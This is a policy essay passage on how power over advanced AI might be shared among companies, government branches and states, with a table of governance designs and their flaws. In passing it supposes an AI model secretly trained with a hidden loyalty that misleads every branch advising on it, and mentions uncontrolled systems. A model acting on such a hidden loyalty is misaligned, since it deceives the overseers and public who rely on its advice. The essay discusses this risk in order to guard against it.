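When a few people hold most of the power, they can collude or fight one another, and the Roman republic suffered from both. In 60 BC, Caesar, Pompey and Crassus secretly agreed to help one another dominate the republic, which divided power among many offices. Crassus died seven years later, and by 49 BC Caesar and Pompey were at war.

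AI companies already coordinate with one another and with the government. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed September's White House Accord and that its commitments are voluntary. When the cryptography statements came out in December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the accord and called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

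Cooperation of this kind is useful when the secret is a way to break encryption, but it would be dangerous if the secret were a surveillance programme or a model with a hidden loyalty. The people best able to notice the problem would already be used to agreeing on what to tell the public. Auditors who report to a legislature as well as the president would make such collusion harder.

Branches of government are promising holders of advanced AI because their duties already conflict. A parliament or a court could afford to run a strong open-weight model on its own servers, which would give it an adviser that neither the executive nor an AI company could switch off. If every branch rented the same company's model, and that model had been secretly trained to serve someone's interests, its advice could mislead all of them.

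States are better able to resist each other, but their conflicts are more dangerous. A country that expected its rival's AI to become unbeatable next year might attack while it still had a chance. Inspections could reduce that fear if they let each side see that the other wasn't about to pull ahead.

### What each design solves and what it inherits

| Arrangement | Objection it largely meets | Objection it inherits |
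|---|---|---|
| Tiers by capability | Universal access gives criminals the strongest models | The operator of the top tier has much of a monopolist's power |
| Defenders first | An open release helps attackers and defenders at the same moment | The head start runs out, and a few people choose who gets it |
| Shares in one company | A single owner keeps the profits and shuts out other countries | Founders may keep control, and a government can seize the machines |
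| Votes over a few AIs | A small group decides for everyone | Whoever can retrain the AI can ignore the vote |
| Several holders | Nobody has the means to resist a single owner | The holders can collude, race or fight |

All of these arrangements allow somebody to build advanced AI, so they offer little to people who fear a system that obeys no one. Toh and Jain come closest to a ban, because they would forbid anyone to build AI above a certain capability, but they leave that limit to a separate proposal. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several, though the leading developer's freedom to slow down probably matters more for preventing an uncontrolled system than who owns the shares.
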